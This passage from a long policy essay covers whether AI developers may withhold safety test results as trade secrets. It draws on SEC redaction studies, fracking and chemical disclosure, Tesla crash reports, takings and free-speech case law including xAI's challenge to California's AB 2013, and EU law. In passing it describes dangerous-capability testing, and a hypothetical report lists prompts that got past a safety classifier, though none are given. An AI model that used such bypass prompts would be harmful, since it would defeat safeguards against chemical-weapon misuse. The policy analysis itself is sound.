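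A listed company also has to be careful about what it says outside its filings. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Courts often consider promises like this too vague for investors to rely on. A more precise claim, such as that a model passed every safety test before release, would be easy to check against the company's records. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about registration statements, the Supreme Court said that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut its basis. The imaginary developer would therefore risk misleading investors if its prospectus said "We believe our safeguards are adequate" without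 giving the failure rate.

No court has yet decided whether Anthropic's prospectus was misleading, because the shares haven't traded for long enough. Investors bought them eagerly despite the warnings, and the price rose by more than 34 per cent on the first day. They may have thought the dangers were unlikely or already reflected in the price, but they couldn't have taken into account any test results they hadn't seen.

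### Whose losses count

A prospectus helps investors decide what a share is worth, so harm to other people matters only if it could also cost shareholders money. Some of it will, through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, but shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth.

Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance that a developer worth $30 billion will contribute to a pandemic that causes $2 trillion of damage. The expected cost to society is $60 billion. Shareholders can lose at most $30 billion, so their expected loss is $900 million. It would still be $900 million if the pandemic caused a tenth of the damage. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, any further damage makes no difference under securities law. Insurance can't be relied on to cover the rest. Anthropic itself warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

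Many shareholders would care about a pandemic for other reasons, since it would damage the rest of their investments and might kill them. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. An investor could argue that people who buy shares in such a company reasonably want to know about dangers to outsiders. This argument has some force, but courts have usually asked how a fact affects the value of the company's own shares, and one bad test may hardly affect the value of a $1.5 trillion company.

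Most of these rules don't apply to private companies. Rule 10b-5 does apply when they sell shares, so they can't lie to the funds that back them, but they can negotiate in private over what those funds see. They don't have to publish annual reports, risk factors or notices of cyber incidents unless they have many shareholders. The Business Times' *Anthropic approaches final IPO hurdle after tech stocks churn* reported in November that OpenAI doesn't plan to sell shares to the public before 2027. OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Until it lists, it can show a bad test result to investors it chooses under a confidentiality agreement, and securities law won't require it to tell anyone else.

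## Evidence on how companies use confidentiality claims

The permissive view is easier to defend if companies claim secrecy mostly to protect real secrets rather than to hide bad news. Researchers usually can't check this directly because the withheld information is still secret, so they rely on indirect signs, such as which companies withhold information and how those companies perform afterwards.

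### Who redacts contracts

The best data come from the contracts that listed companies file with the SEC, because companies have to mark what they redact. Until 2019 they also needed the SEC's permission, which meant sending its staff an unredacted copy and justifying each deletion.

Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, found that companies in competitive industries were more likely to redact, which fits Verrecchia's earlier threshold model. Companies making losses were also more likely to redact, which is harder to interpret because a struggling company has both more to fear from competitors and more to hide. Investors seemed to notice the redactions. Trading fell, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, as it does when traders suspect that others know more than they do.

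*Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, 2016) describes a study by Boone, Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson of 2,199 companies that went public between 1996 and 2011. About 40 per cent redacted something from at least one important contract. These companies were younger than the rest, spent more on research, faced more competition and more often had venture capital backing.

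Companies that redacted information took 13 days longer to go public, and their shares rose about seven percentage points more on the first day, which means the companies had sold them too cheaply. On a $100 million offering, the difference is about $7 million, which goes to the first buyers instead of the company. A company is unlikely to accept that loss to hide something trivial, but it might do so to hide either a valuable secret or a serious problem.

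The companies' later performance suggests that most were protecting valuable secrets. For three years after going public, they were more profitable and their sales grew faster than others in their industry. Their insiders also sold their shares more slowly, which would be unlikely if they knew of hidden bad news. This is the best evidence for the permissive view, but it comes from a period when SEC staff read the unredacted text.

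A later study found both motives. *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the accounting professors Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Lixin Su, uses short selling, which profits from a fall in the share price, as a sign of bad news that managers knew and the market didn't. Companies asked to redact more in the quarter after short selling was unusually high, even after the researchers allowed for competition. The link was stronger where the chief executive had more to gain from a high share price, and where lawsuits and watchful institutional investors were less of a threat.

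Companies that redacted while short selling was high tended to do badly afterwards, while those that redacted while it was low tended to do well. The professors cite Tesla as one example, which made almost 3,000 redactions in two quarters of 2017 in which it lost $955 million. This doesn't show that a particular redaction hid bad news, since a company in trouble may also sign unusual contracts whose terms really are sensitive.

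### When companies no longer had to ask

In 2019 the SEC let companies redact contracts without asking first if the redacted terms were immaterial and disclosing them would cause competitive harm. Wilhelm and Byrne's *Silent Treatment* estimates how many redacted exhibits companies filed before and after the change. The last column compares that number with the total number of exhibits in the two categories that contain most of the redacted contracts.

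| Year | Redacted exhibits | Redacted exhibits per 100 filed in the two categories |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,192 | 10 |
| 2018 | 2,404 | 11 |
| 2019 | 2,704 | 14 |
| 2020 | 3,944 | 18 |
| 2021 | 4,968 | 19 |
| 2022 | 4,247 | 19 |

The 2022 figure is about 61 per cent above the average for 2012 to 2018. Most of the increase came before November 2020, when the SEC dropped the competitive-harm requirement after the *Argus Leader* ruling. So the end of prior approval seems to have mattered more than the looser standard.

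Some of the increase is probably harmless. Asking permission to redact cost a company between $5,000 and $20,000 in legal fees, so small companies may have published terms they would have preferred to redact. Companies also had to use new wording after 2019, so Wilhelm and Byrne had to search for different phrases, which may have affected the count. They think cost explains a significant part of the rise, but suspect that many companies are testing how much they can redact.

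The SEC's record before 2019 gives a rough idea of how much companies overclaimed. From 2014 to 2018, it formally denied only one confidentiality request. Companies withdrew 1 per cent of requests after the staff decided the information was too material to redact, and the staff approved another 11 per cent only after the company had cut back or changed its redactions. So about one request in eight asked for too much, even though the companies knew the staff would read the full text.

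Some evidence suggests that redacted terms matter to investors. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022), in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, found that insiders traded more after their company filed a redacted contract than after it filed a complete one, and that share prices took longer to absorb new information. Companies redacted more often after the 2019 change, and the difference in insider trading grew. Insiders might trade more for other reasons, but redacting an immaterial term shouldn't give them much of an advantage.

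### Terms moved to another document

All these studies count redactions that companies admitted to. Saavedra (2023), in *Do firms follow the SEC's confidential treatment protocols?*, looked for redactions that companies had not admitted to. He read 2,204 loan contracts that American companies signed between 1995 and 2012, and checked whether each one disclosed the lender's fees.

About 73 per cent of the contracts withheld something, but fewer than 1 per cent mentioned a request for the SEC's permission, so undeclared omissions outnumbered declared redactions by about 80 to one. In nearly all the undeclared cases, the contract required the company to pay certain fees as "separately agreed", and the company didn't file the letter that set them out.

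Saavedra obtained seven of the secret letters and estimated that the missing fees averaged 1.11 per cent of the loan each year, compared with an average interest margin of 2.80 per cent. The sample is very small, and he had to make assumptions about how long each loan would last. Using a side letter let a company avoid asking the SEC for permission to redact its fees, which the SEC might well have refused because it treats interest expense as ineligible for redaction.

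Companies may withhold fees for reasons other than fear that a competitor will copy something. Those that paid unusually high interest for their industry, or had no credit rating, were more likely to withhold fees, which suggests that some wanted to hide signs of weakness. Lenders also had a motive, since they didn't want other borrowers to see what they charged and ask for the same terms.

Saavedra doesn't claim that all these companies broke the rules, because some may have found a lawful way to divide up their contracts. He also studied only contracts that limit the borrower's capital spending, which make up about a quarter of those in the loan database he used.

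He could count the omissions only because the contracts mentioned the side letters. The imaginary developer's vague summary doesn't show that a failure rate was left out, so even a researcher who read every transparency report in California couldn't count that omission.

### Secret ingredients in fracking fluid

Fracking companies extract oil and gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure. Many states require them to list the ingredients on FracFocus, a public website with close links to the industry, but nearly all let them withhold the names of chemicals as trade secrets.

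Early studies of fracking disclosures found that companies withheld more as disclosure became compulsory. According to Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?*, the EPA found a withholding rate of 11 per cent between 2011 and 2013. Kate Konschnik and Archana Dayalu of Harvard found a rate of 16.5 per cent between 2013 and April 2015. Konschnik had expected companies to become more comfortable with disclosure. The rate may have risen because the companies that reported voluntarily in the early years had less to hide.

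FracFocus then tried to remove the reason for secrecy. A traditional form lists each product with its ingredients, so a competitor could work out the recipe. Under what FracFocus calls the systems approach, a company lists its products in one place and all their ingredients in another. Competitors can see which chemicals went into the well but not which product each came from.

If companies withheld names mainly to protect their recipes, the new format should have led them to disclose much more. Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi (2020) tested this on 108,137 forms in *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18*. From July to September 2016, the year the new format became the default, companies withheld at least one ingredient on 76 per cent of the new forms, compared with 93 per cent of the traditional ones. By the last quarter of 2018, the figures were 88 per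 cent for the new forms and 85 per cent for the traditional ones.

The companies kept claiming secrecy after most of the harm from copying should have passed, which weakens the case for secrecy. But this doesn't prove that they were hiding dangerous chemicals. Sometimes the secret may be that a company uses a certain chemical at all, much as the existence of an AI capability can be a secret. Companies may also have marked ingredients as secret out of habit, since few states check these claims.

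The headline figure also exaggerates how much companies withhold. The average form listed about 35 ingredients, and one missing name is enough to count the whole form. If companies withheld 6 per cent of ingredients at random, the share of forms with a gap would be

1 − 0.94³⁵ ≈ 0.89, or 89 per cent.

The companies marked 18 per cent of the entries as secret or unavailable, and some of those entries may each represent several chemicals.

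More recent data show no improvement. Underhill, Allison and colleagues (2024) found in *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* that the share of forms with at least one secret ingredient rose from 79.3 per cent in 2014 to 87.5 per cent in 2022. The weight of secret ingredients roughly quadrupled to 2.96 billion pounds a year. Part of that increase is less alarming, because each job used much more fluid and companies increasingly claimed secrecy for the sand-like grains that hold the cracks open.

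Some of the claims look careless, because companies marked a chemical's identification number as secret and then named the chemical in the next box. The names include ethylene glycol, a common antifreeze, and 1,4-dioxane, a solvent that probably causes cancer. The descriptions aren't always accurate, but if these are, the claims didn't keep the chemicals' identities secret.

Manufacturers also keep secret some chemicals that people near fracking wells would want to know about. One author, whose report covered Pennsylvania, told NPR that manufacturers had withheld the identities of 41 of 62 fracking chemicals, and that EPA records suggested the secret ones might seriously harm people's health.

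### Chemical companies and the EPA

Before Congress reformed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, companies could usually mark information confidential without explaining why. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95 per cent of companies' notices of new chemicals contained some information marked confidential. The Environmental Protection Agency challenged only about 14 claims a year, mostly ones covering health and safety studies, and companies withdrew nearly all of these.

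The EPA chose to challenge confidentiality claims that it already thought were wrong, so the outcome doesn't show that nearly all the other claims were bad. But the challenged claims mostly concerned studies that the Act specifically excluded from confidentiality protection. Companies had claimed confidentiality for them anyway, and withdrew the claims when challenged.

Since 2016, companies have had to substantiate most confidentiality claims when they make them. The EPA must review nearly all claims that hide a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the others, and most claims lapse after ten years unless the company renews them.

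The reform's effect is hard to measure. In February 2019 the EPA published an updated inventory in which about 7,800 of the 40,700 chemicals in active use, or 19 per cent, still had secret identities. But the agency hadn't finished reviewing companies' confidentiality claims, so the figure includes any claims it would later reject.

In April 2019 the D.C. Circuit found that the EPA had wrongly failed to ask companies whether a competitor could identify the chemical by analysing the product. If a competitor could, keeping the chemical's identity secret would protect little. An AI law should require the regulator to ask whether a competitor could learn the withheld finding by buying access to the model and testing it. A competitor could often discover the one-in-twenty failure rate this way.

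### Tesla's crash reports

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which a driver-assistance system was in use. It publishes the reports, but lets companies claim confidentiality for the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for. Tesla has routinely claimed all three, so its published reports have a notice that the text "may contain confidential business information" where the account of the crash would be.

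The word "may" means the agency is publishing Tesla's claim, not a decision that the claim is right. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, lets the public read its accounts of crashes, so such accounts are not inherently secret.

The Washington Post sued the agency for the missing information. In June 2025 Tesla asked the court to reject the request, arguing that competitors could use the information to assess how well each version of its system worked. That worry is reasonable for the version numbers, but knowing that one version crashes less than another doesn't tell a competitor how to build it. Buyers would also care about the comparison, and Tesla might lose some of them. Under *Argus Leader*, though, Tesla may not need to show competitive harm.

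Because of the redactions, readers can count the reported crashes but often can't tell what went wrong. Readers of an AI safety report have the same problem when it gives a failure rate without describing the testing.

### What AI developers leave out

AI developers have produced far less evidence of this kind, because they never marked most of the omissions in their reports as redactions. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared what companies had published about models available in early 2025.

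| Company and models | Dangerous-capability results published |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Before and after safeguards |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Before safeguards, using "low-refusal" versions that it didn't clearly define |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | After safeguards, with little detail about the method |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | A statement that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" for malicious actors |
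| Alibaba, Qwen-2.5 | Basic results after safeguards |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None |

Bowen and colleagues don't report that any of these companies gave a commercial reason for the gaps. DeepSeek may have hidden bad results or never run the tests, and a reader can't tell which. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, this uncertainty protects companies that stay silent.

The comparison went out of date quickly. The July 2025 post still criticised OpenAI for not releasing a system card for o3, which OpenAI had published in April. In May, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 described tests of a version without safeguards and gave refusal rates for the finished model. So at least one company filled the gap within months, before any law required it. The table is therefore not good evidence of what developers publish now.

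Outsiders can recover some missing results by testing the models themselves. Bowen and colleagues rewrote chemistry exam questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with about half of them, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with fewer than 15 per cent. But the researchers had no access to the versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' dangerous knowledge from harmless-looking exam questions. A company therefore takes much less risk in hiding results from tests run before safeguards were added than in hiding results from later tests, which a customer might reproduce.

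Published research has similar gaps without stated reasons. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability by five AI companies and six universities. The companies' papers increasingly covered alignment and testing before release, with less on problems after release, such as bias. The companies may have wanted to avoid embarrassing findings about products on sale, but companies also choose topics because their researchers find them interesting or regulators ask about them. Counting published papers can't show how many a company decided not to publish.

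Marked redactions are easier to study, but few people outside the companies have examined them. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the most useful source. METR accepted all five redactions in the report on Claude Opus 4.6, most of which Anthropic had made for commercial reasons.

Five redactions are too few to show that AI developers rarely overclaim confidentiality, and companies that invite reviewers are likely to be those with the least to fear from a review. The SEC's experience suggests that companies redact more freely when nobody reads the full text first, as is normally the case under California's law.

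A report without redactions can still be incomplete, as METR found with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Ranking developers by the number of redactions in their reports would miss such gaps and reward developers for replacing an openly marked redaction with a vague sentence.

To count omissions, researchers would need a list of the tests that each developer ran, including those it chose not to report. The list could leave out the results, so it would reveal much less to competitors than the reports do, though a few test names might reveal a developer's plans. With such a list, researchers could do for AI what Saavedra did for loans, and find out how often developers ran a test but never reported the result.

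## Whether governments may compel publication of a trade secret

Companies seem to claim more secrecy when nobody checks their claims, so a legislature might narrow the exemption and require developers to publish even some genuine trade secrets. In the United States, a developer could challenge such a law under the Fifth and First Amendments. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, which can include trade secrets. The First Amendment protects free speech, including some freedom to stay silent.

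### Monsanto's pesticide data

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental studies of its pesticides, which it gave to the EPA to get the products approved. In 1978 Congress let the agency publish most of this material and use it to assess competitors' products. Monsanto sued, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that the company's rights in each study depended on the secrecy rules in force when it submitted the study.

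| When Monsanto submitted the study | What the law said at the time | Could publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | It made no promise of secrecy | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Companies could mark trade secrets, and the agency could not publish them | Yes |
| From October 1, 1978 | The agency could publish most test data | No |

Before 1972, the government had not promised secrecy, and the Court thought a company in such a heavily regulated industry should have realised that the government might one day publish the information it held. Between 1972 and 1978, the government's promise gave Monsanto a reasonable expectation of secrecy. After that, the company knew the agency might publish its studies and could decide whether American approval was worth that risk.

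The Court didn't block publication of even the 1972 to 1978 studies. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take property for public use if it pays, so Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards. A takings claim may therefore make a disclosure law expensive without stopping it.

In a footnote, the Court explained that a trade secret is valuable because it gives its owner an advantage over competitors. If publication reveals that a pesticide has harmful side effects, and sales fall because customers value the product less, that loss is not the taking of a trade secret. By the same reasoning, the developer in the example couldn't demand compensation for losing the hospital contract.

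### Cigarette ingredients

In 1996 Massachusetts required tobacco companies to give the state a list of the ingredients in each brand, ordered by weight. The state could publish a list if its health department found that doing so could reduce risks to public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the full First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, ruled that the law was an unconstitutional taking.

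The lead opinion accepted that the companies had good reason to expect secrecy, since they had developed their recipes under laws that protected those recipes. It called the economic impact "potentially tremendous" because the lists would make the brands much easier to copy. It also said that a state that destroys valuable trade secrets should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect". *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes both passages against California.

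Massachusetts had argued that disclosure was a condition of selling cigarettes in the state, just as it was a condition of registering a pesticide after 1978. The lead opinion rejected this because a company doesn't need a special favour from the government to sell a lawful product. The Supreme Court later took a similar view in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), on a rule requiring farmers to hand over part of their raisin crop. It distinguished *Monsanto* on the ground that raisins are a healthy snack, not dangerous pesticides. A state would argue that a model able to help someone make a pathogen is more like a pesticide. The developer could answer that, unlike a pesticide company, it needs no approval to sell its product.

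The cigarette case helps a developer that wants to protect its filter design more than one that wants to hide a failure rate, because the ingredient lists were nearly recipes, while a test result shows how the finished product behaves.

The First Circuit's ruling doesn't bind courts in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report on their prices and lets the state publish trade secrets when the public interest requires it. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) supported the drug companies' request for Supreme Court review. In its own case, xAI distinguishes narrower laws that make officials assess the public's need for each disclosure. The override that Hattingh proposed for AI laws would require such an assessment, so the Oregon ruling helps his proposal more than it would help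 a blanket rule.

### Applying the Penn Central factors to safety results

Courts usually weigh three factors to decide whether a regulation goes so far that it amounts to a taking: the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. The factors come from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the Supreme Court found no taking when the city refused to let the owners of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it.

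Suppose a law requires the imaginary developer to publish a summary of its safety results, with no exemption for trade secrets. The developer says it expects to lose $190 million when hospitals choose other suppliers and $10 million when competitors use the results to improve their own filters. Under the *Monsanto* footnote, only the $10 million can support a takings claim. That amount would rise if the law also required the developer to publish its test questions or the design of its filters.

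A developer's expectations depend on the law in force when it runs its tests. SB 53 currently lets developers redact trade secrets. If California repealed that permission in 2028, a developer could compare the results it had redacted in 2026 and 2027 with the studies Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978. The comparison isn't exact, because Monsanto gave its data to the government in return for a promise, while an AI developer normally keeps its unredacted results. Legislators could avoid most of the problem by applying a narrower exemption only to tests that developers run after it takes effect.

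In a takings claim, courts consider a law's purpose when they assess its character. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) thinks SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are safer from such claims than a law about training data, because they address the risk of mass deaths and exempt trade secrets. Removing the exemption would therefore make them more vulnerable.

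Governments have also long required sellers to tell buyers what is in a product. In *Corn Products Refining v. Eddy* (1919), a case about syrup labels, the Supreme Court said that a manufacturer has no constitutional right to sell goods without giving buyers fair information about them. A failure rate of one in twenty is fair information about a filter. On all three factors, a state has a good case for requiring the developer to publish that rate and a much weaker one for requiring it to publish the method.

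### xAI's case against California

California's AB 2013 has no trade-secret exemption. It requires developers of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers models released since the start of 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains that the summary must address 12 topics, including:

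- the sources or owners of the datasets
- their size, for which ranges and estimates are sometimes enough
- whether they contain personal information or material protected by intellectual property rights
- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data

The law exempts systems used only for security, for operating aircraft, or for national defence. It sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

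xAI sued on December 29, 2025. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it during the lawsuit. It said its trade secrets included the sources and sizes of its datasets and its ways of cleaning them. To show why a source might matter, its motion gives the example of legal data. Most developers would think of the courts' own websites, but one that also used a less obvious collection might train a better model, and competitors would copy it once they knew.

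xAI made two takings claims. It argued first that the law was a taking in itself, like a seizure of land, because the right to exclude others is the whole value of a secret. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won a claim of this kind over a trade secret. One difficulty is that publication destroys the secret instead of transferring it to the government.

xAI's second claim relied on the *Penn Central* factors. The company said it had begun investing in its data in early 2023, almost a year before a legislator introduced the bill, and had expected the law to protect its secrets. Hattingh replies that American states have long required companies to disclose things for the public's benefit, and that nobody could have relied on a tradition of secrecy for AI training data because the industry was too new. He thinks xAI has a better point about older models. A company can avoid a new disclosure rule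 by staying out of the California market, but it can't undo a release from 2023.

xAI also called the law unconstitutionally vague. The statute doesn't define "dataset", and the company said it couldn't tell whether a summary had to be 100 words or 100 pages. This argument sits awkwardly with the takings claims, because a summary of 100 words might not reveal any secret at all. As a precaution, xAI had already published a short summary that, by its own account, gave no secrets away. It feared that California would demand more. OpenAI and Anthropic had also posted summaries, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that if California accepts those, xAI would have to show why its own summary must reveal more.

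On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry. xAI had explained how a developer might suffer if competitors learned about its data, but it had not shown that the required summary would expose any particular xAI secret.

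A company can't describe its secret in a public court filing, but it can ask the judge for permission to file the details under seal. The hypothetical developer would need to make that request and explain what a competitor could build after learning its failure rate. PTC Therapeutics lost its European case for much the same reason as xAI.

### When the government makes a company speak

xAI's other claim was that AB 2013 forces it to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts use for such laws.

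Courts apply strict scrutiny by default to laws that compel speech. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws meet that standard.

Courts often apply the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980) to commercial speech, such as advertising. The government must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary.

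The easiest test for the government to pass comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court said the state could require him to mention those costs. Under *Zauderer*, a government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass this test, but judges disagree about whether it covers disclosures that don't correct misleading advertising.

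xAI asked for strict scrutiny. It argued that the law dictates the content of its speech, and that the exemptions for security, aircraft and defence favour some viewpoints over others. It also cited a legislative analysis that said the disclosures would help to identify bias, and claimed that California was trying to influence what its models say.

Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare AI models. He found that the remark about bias came from one of the bill's supporters, not from a legislator or the statute. But he hesitated to apply *Zauderer*, since the law has little to do with misleading advertising, and used the *Central Hudson* test instead. He said it was too early to tell whether California had asked for more than it needed, and warned that xAI might still have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" of its speech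 claim as the case developed.

### The appeal

xAI took the case to the Ninth Circuit and called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered that its law regulates "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. A supporting brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and a coalition of scholars and civil society groups compared the summary to an ingredient label.

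The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also sided with California on the speech claim. The Institute's summary of its brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), says that large technology companies control what the public can learn about how their systems work. The Institute wants courts to apply a relaxed standard to laws that help accurate information about commercial products reach the public. It argues that AB 2013 is constitutional under that standard because the law informs users and doesn't seem to burden xAI's speech unduly. The brief is good evidence that free-speech advocates can support compulsory disclosure, though its reasoning applies only to accurate information about a product.

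Three judges heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that they appeared sceptical of xAI's position and mentioned recent Ninth Circuit decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judge Danielle Forrest also pressed California's lawyer on where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until it does. Developers still have to publish their summaries in the meantime.

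### When a risk assessment is more than a fact

Requiring a risk assessment could be harder to defend than requiring a list of data sources, because an assessment may include opinions. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies address controversial topics in terms the state had chosen. It also blocked part of a law on children's online safety because that part required businesses to "opine on" the risk that children would see harmful content.

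Scientific disagreement can also make a compulsory warning unconstitutional. The Ninth Circuit rejected California's cancer warning for glyphosate because experts disagreed about whether the weedkiller causes cancer, the same disagreement between public bodies that made the glyphosate studies worth publishing in Europe. But the Ninth Circuit had earlier upheld a city's rule requiring phone shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow.

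An AI safety report can contain both facts and disputed judgements. In the invented trial with 40 novices, the numbers who succeeded with and without the model's help are facts. Whether they show that the model "meaningfully helps" people make weapons is a judgement on which experts could reasonably disagree. The one-in-twenty failure rate is also a fact, provided the developer says how the testers worked. A statement that the remaining risk of catastrophe is low or high is an opinion.

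SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments a developer conducts under its own framework, so California can argue that it only makes companies report what they have already concluded. The Ninth Circuit suggested in the social media case that a state might be able to require a company to disclose its existing policies. But SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk and lists what the framework must cover. A developer could argue that these provisions force it to judge its products in the state's terms, as the children's safety law did.

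The developer might also deny that a risk assessment is commercial speech. The hospital group would use the assessment to choose a supplier, but most people whom a pathogen could harm aren't the developer's customers. The danger to these outsiders helps the state answer a takings claim, but it also makes the assessment look less like information about a commercial transaction. A legislature should therefore state that it intends to inform customers as well as protect everyone else.

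A California law compelling publication might survive strict scrutiny, since preventing mass deaths is surely a compelling interest. The state would have more difficulty showing that publication was necessary. A developer would say that the state could ask for its full results in confidence, as the European Union does. California could answer that neither hospitals nor independent scientists would then see the evidence. The law would have a better chance if it required companies to publish test results and basic facts about the testing, but left them free to give their own views of both.

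### What the xAI case can't settle

The Ninth Circuit is deciding only whether to block AB 2013 while the lawsuit continues. If xAI loses because it never identified a secret, it will remain unclear what happens when a company does identify one. A win for xAI because AB 2013 has no trade-secret exemption would leave SB 53 largely unaffected.

Training data also differs from test results. A detailed list of sources could help a competitor reproduce a model, much as a list of ingredients could help someone copy a cigarette. xAI itself argues that customers care more about how a model performs than about its data, and that tests by developers and outside certifiers are far more useful to them. It also complains that AB 2013 "does not compel developers to alert the public to risks or dangers". California could quote these passages if xAI challenged a duty to publish safety findings.

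A ruling on speech could reach much further than one on takings. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that if the court applies strict scrutiny to AB 2013 in a broad opinion, companies could use that opinion to challenge the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Even intermediate scrutiny would give them stronger grounds to sue, and some could win injunctions that suspend a law for months. Supporters of AB 2013 told Transformer they think xAI will probably lose. A redaction clause would give little protection against a successful speech claim, because the developer would be objecting to publishing the report at all, whether or not it contained a secret.

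### European law

European legislators have more freedom to require publication. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive protects companies from people who obtain or use their secrets unlawfully, but Article 1 leaves in place any EU or national rule that requires disclosure to the public or to authorities in the public interest. A new law could therefore, without amending the directive, require AI developers to publish safety findings that contain trade secrets.

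Such a law would still have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects property and the freedom to conduct a business. Article 52 allows limits on these rights if the limits are set out in law, preserve the essence of the rights, and are necessary and proportionate to an aim in the general interest.

The Court of Justice applied proportionality to compulsory disclosure in *ABNA* (2005), before the Charter became binding. After the mad cow disease crisis, the EU had required makers of animal feed to list the percentage of each ingredient on the label, within a margin of 15 per cent, and to give the exact percentages to any customer who asked. The court upheld the labelling rule but struck down the duty to reveal exact percentages, because it could expose a company's recipes to competitors and wasn't needed to protect public health. By the same reasoning, a European law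 could probably require the imaginary developer to publish its failure rate and describe its testing, but it would be harder to justify requiring the developer to disclose its filter settings.

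## A sample safety report under different exemptions

A legislature that writes an exemption has to deal with whole reports, which mix findings, methods and business details. Suppose a second invented developer is about to launch a model in California. It has tested the model on 200 tasks that somebody planning a chemical attack would have to solve. Its draft safety report contains six items:

1. Without safeguards, the model completes 76 of the tasks (38%).
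2. With safeguards on, it completes 4 (2%).
3. A new testing technique raised the result without safeguards from 30 tasks (15%) to 76.
4. The report gives the recipe for the classifier, a filter that screens requests and answers.
5. It also gives the prompts that got past the classifier on the four tasks.
6. A customer may cancel a $200 million contract if the model isn't on sale by March.

The company would like to publish the 2% figure and nothing else.

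A jump from 15% to 38% is plausible. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a voluntary standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The paper cites research in which a single technique, such as giving a model tools, raised its scores enough to rival those of much larger models.

### Six items under four rules

The table assumes that the European serious-prejudice conditions of 2026 apply to each model separately. Under the exclusion, a company cannot withhold findings as commercial secrets but can still withhold dangerous details. The override is Hattingh's, with the attorney general checking each redaction.

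| Item | SB 53's redaction clause | Serious-prejudice test | Exclusion of findings | Override with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% without safeguards | Arguable, probably publish | Arguable, probably publish | Publish | Publish |
| 2% with safeguards | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| New technique | Withhold the technique; the rise from 15% is arguable | Withhold the technique; the rise from 15% is arguable | Publish the rise; the technique is arguable | Publish the rise; the reviewer decides on the technique |
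| Classifier recipe | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
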